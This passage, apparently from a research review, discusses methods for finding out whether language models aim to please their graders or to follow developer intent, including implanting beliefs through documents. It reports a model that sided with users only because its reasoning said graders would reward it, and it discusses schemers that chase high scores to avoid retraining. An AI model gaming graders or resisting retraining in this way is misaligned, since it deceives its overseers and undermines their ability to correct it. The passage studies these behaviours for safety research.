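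### How far behaviour reveals a standard

To tell whether a model wants to please the grader or do what the developers intended, researchers have to create a conflict between the two, and a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users over the grader. It seemed loyal to users, but it explained in its reasoning that graders would reward this choice, which suggests it was trying to please the grader.

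Changing a model's beliefs through documents avoids announcing the test, but it has weaknesses. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the preferences of only one authority at a time, and models assumed that other authorities shared them, so the final version gives the grader and its rival opposite preferences. Jose and Stastny's results raise another doubt, because their model accepted an implanted belief in conversation but did not generalise from later training as the belief would suggest. Højmark and colleagues partly answered such doubts by testing their method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

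According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented its graders internally, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore contributed to what the model did.

None of these results shows whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or, like a schemer, to protect some other goal. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test this. One copy of a model would learn from documents that developers deploy high-scoring models unchanged, and another copy would learn that developers retrain them to have different goals. A model that pursues the score for its own sake should do so equally in both cases, while one that is protecting another goal should pursue it less when a high score would lead to retraining.
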